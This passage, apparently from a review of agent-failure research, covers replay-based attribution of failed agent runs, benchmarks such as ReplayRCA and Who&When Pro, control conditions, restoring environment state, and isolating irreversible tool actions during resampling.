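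Ge and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both group steps by similar meaning, rather than by whether the steps matter together. Neither team computes a covariance matrix of the agents' decisions and extracts clusters from it, as Levin and Chockler do for Atari games.

### Checking a diagnosis by replay

When failure labels come from reading logs, a method can score well by using a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports attribution scores as the gain over a rule based only on a step's position. Always naming the last step as the decisive one is correct 67% to 96% of the time on some existing collections, but is close to chance for failures whose decisive step can be confirmed by replay. Newer benchmarks therefore create or test causes by intervention. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labels that come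 from replaying a run and injecting one error.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores diagnoses of failed agent runs without using labels. A diagnosing model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. A program then restores the state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. As a control, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

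Of 13 models tested on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 gained the most, 51 points (95% interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra gained 43 points and Claude Fable 5.1 gained 36, although the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correction, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In the control, agents restarted from a randomly chosen step and repeated their own original action. They succeeded 27.7% of the time, although every original run had failed. Without this control, a worthless diagnosis could have appeared to produce that success rate.

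Five continuations on each side are enough to compare models over 62 failures, but the score for a single failure has a standard error of up to 32 points. A repair can also succeed without identifying the original mistake. In 17 of the 33 failures that involved images, the agent had never opened an attachment. Two diagnosing models that cannot process images did well on this group, probably because telling the agent to look was often enough.

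The best place to intervene also depends on which agent continues the run. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) tested repairs in a simulated web shop. Using the agent's own replays to choose where to intervene raised reward by 0.17, compared with 0.10 when the replays came from another model. It is therefore better to replay with the same model that failed.

### Restoring the environment

All of this assumes that the analyst can return to the middle of a run. The suites of Pouget and colleagues need only a fresh start, but to resample step 40, the analyst must restore the files, databases and web pages to their state at that step.

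Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, compared restored copies with the original run for 24 saved states from a simulated environment, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Tools failed at random in 5% of calls in one test and 20% in another. Even with the same random seed, the copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower rate and 20 at the higher rate. The five copies of each state always agreed, so comparing them only with one another would not have exposed the problem. The saved states did not record the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed, and restoring this position removed the differences.

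An analyst who averages over many continuations needs only the right probabilities, not an exact replay. She should use new random numbers for each continuation. If 100 continuations share one sequence of tool failures, their outcomes are correlated, and the usual standard error will be too small.

Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, cannot be undone. Shah replaces real tools that have side effects with simulated ones. Resampling makes this precaution more important, because an action that the agent takes in only 1% of continuations will occur about 50 times in 5,000. The rollouts should therefore run in an isolated environment with no real accounts or access to outside systems. Their results apply to the real tools only to the extent that the simulated tools behave like them.
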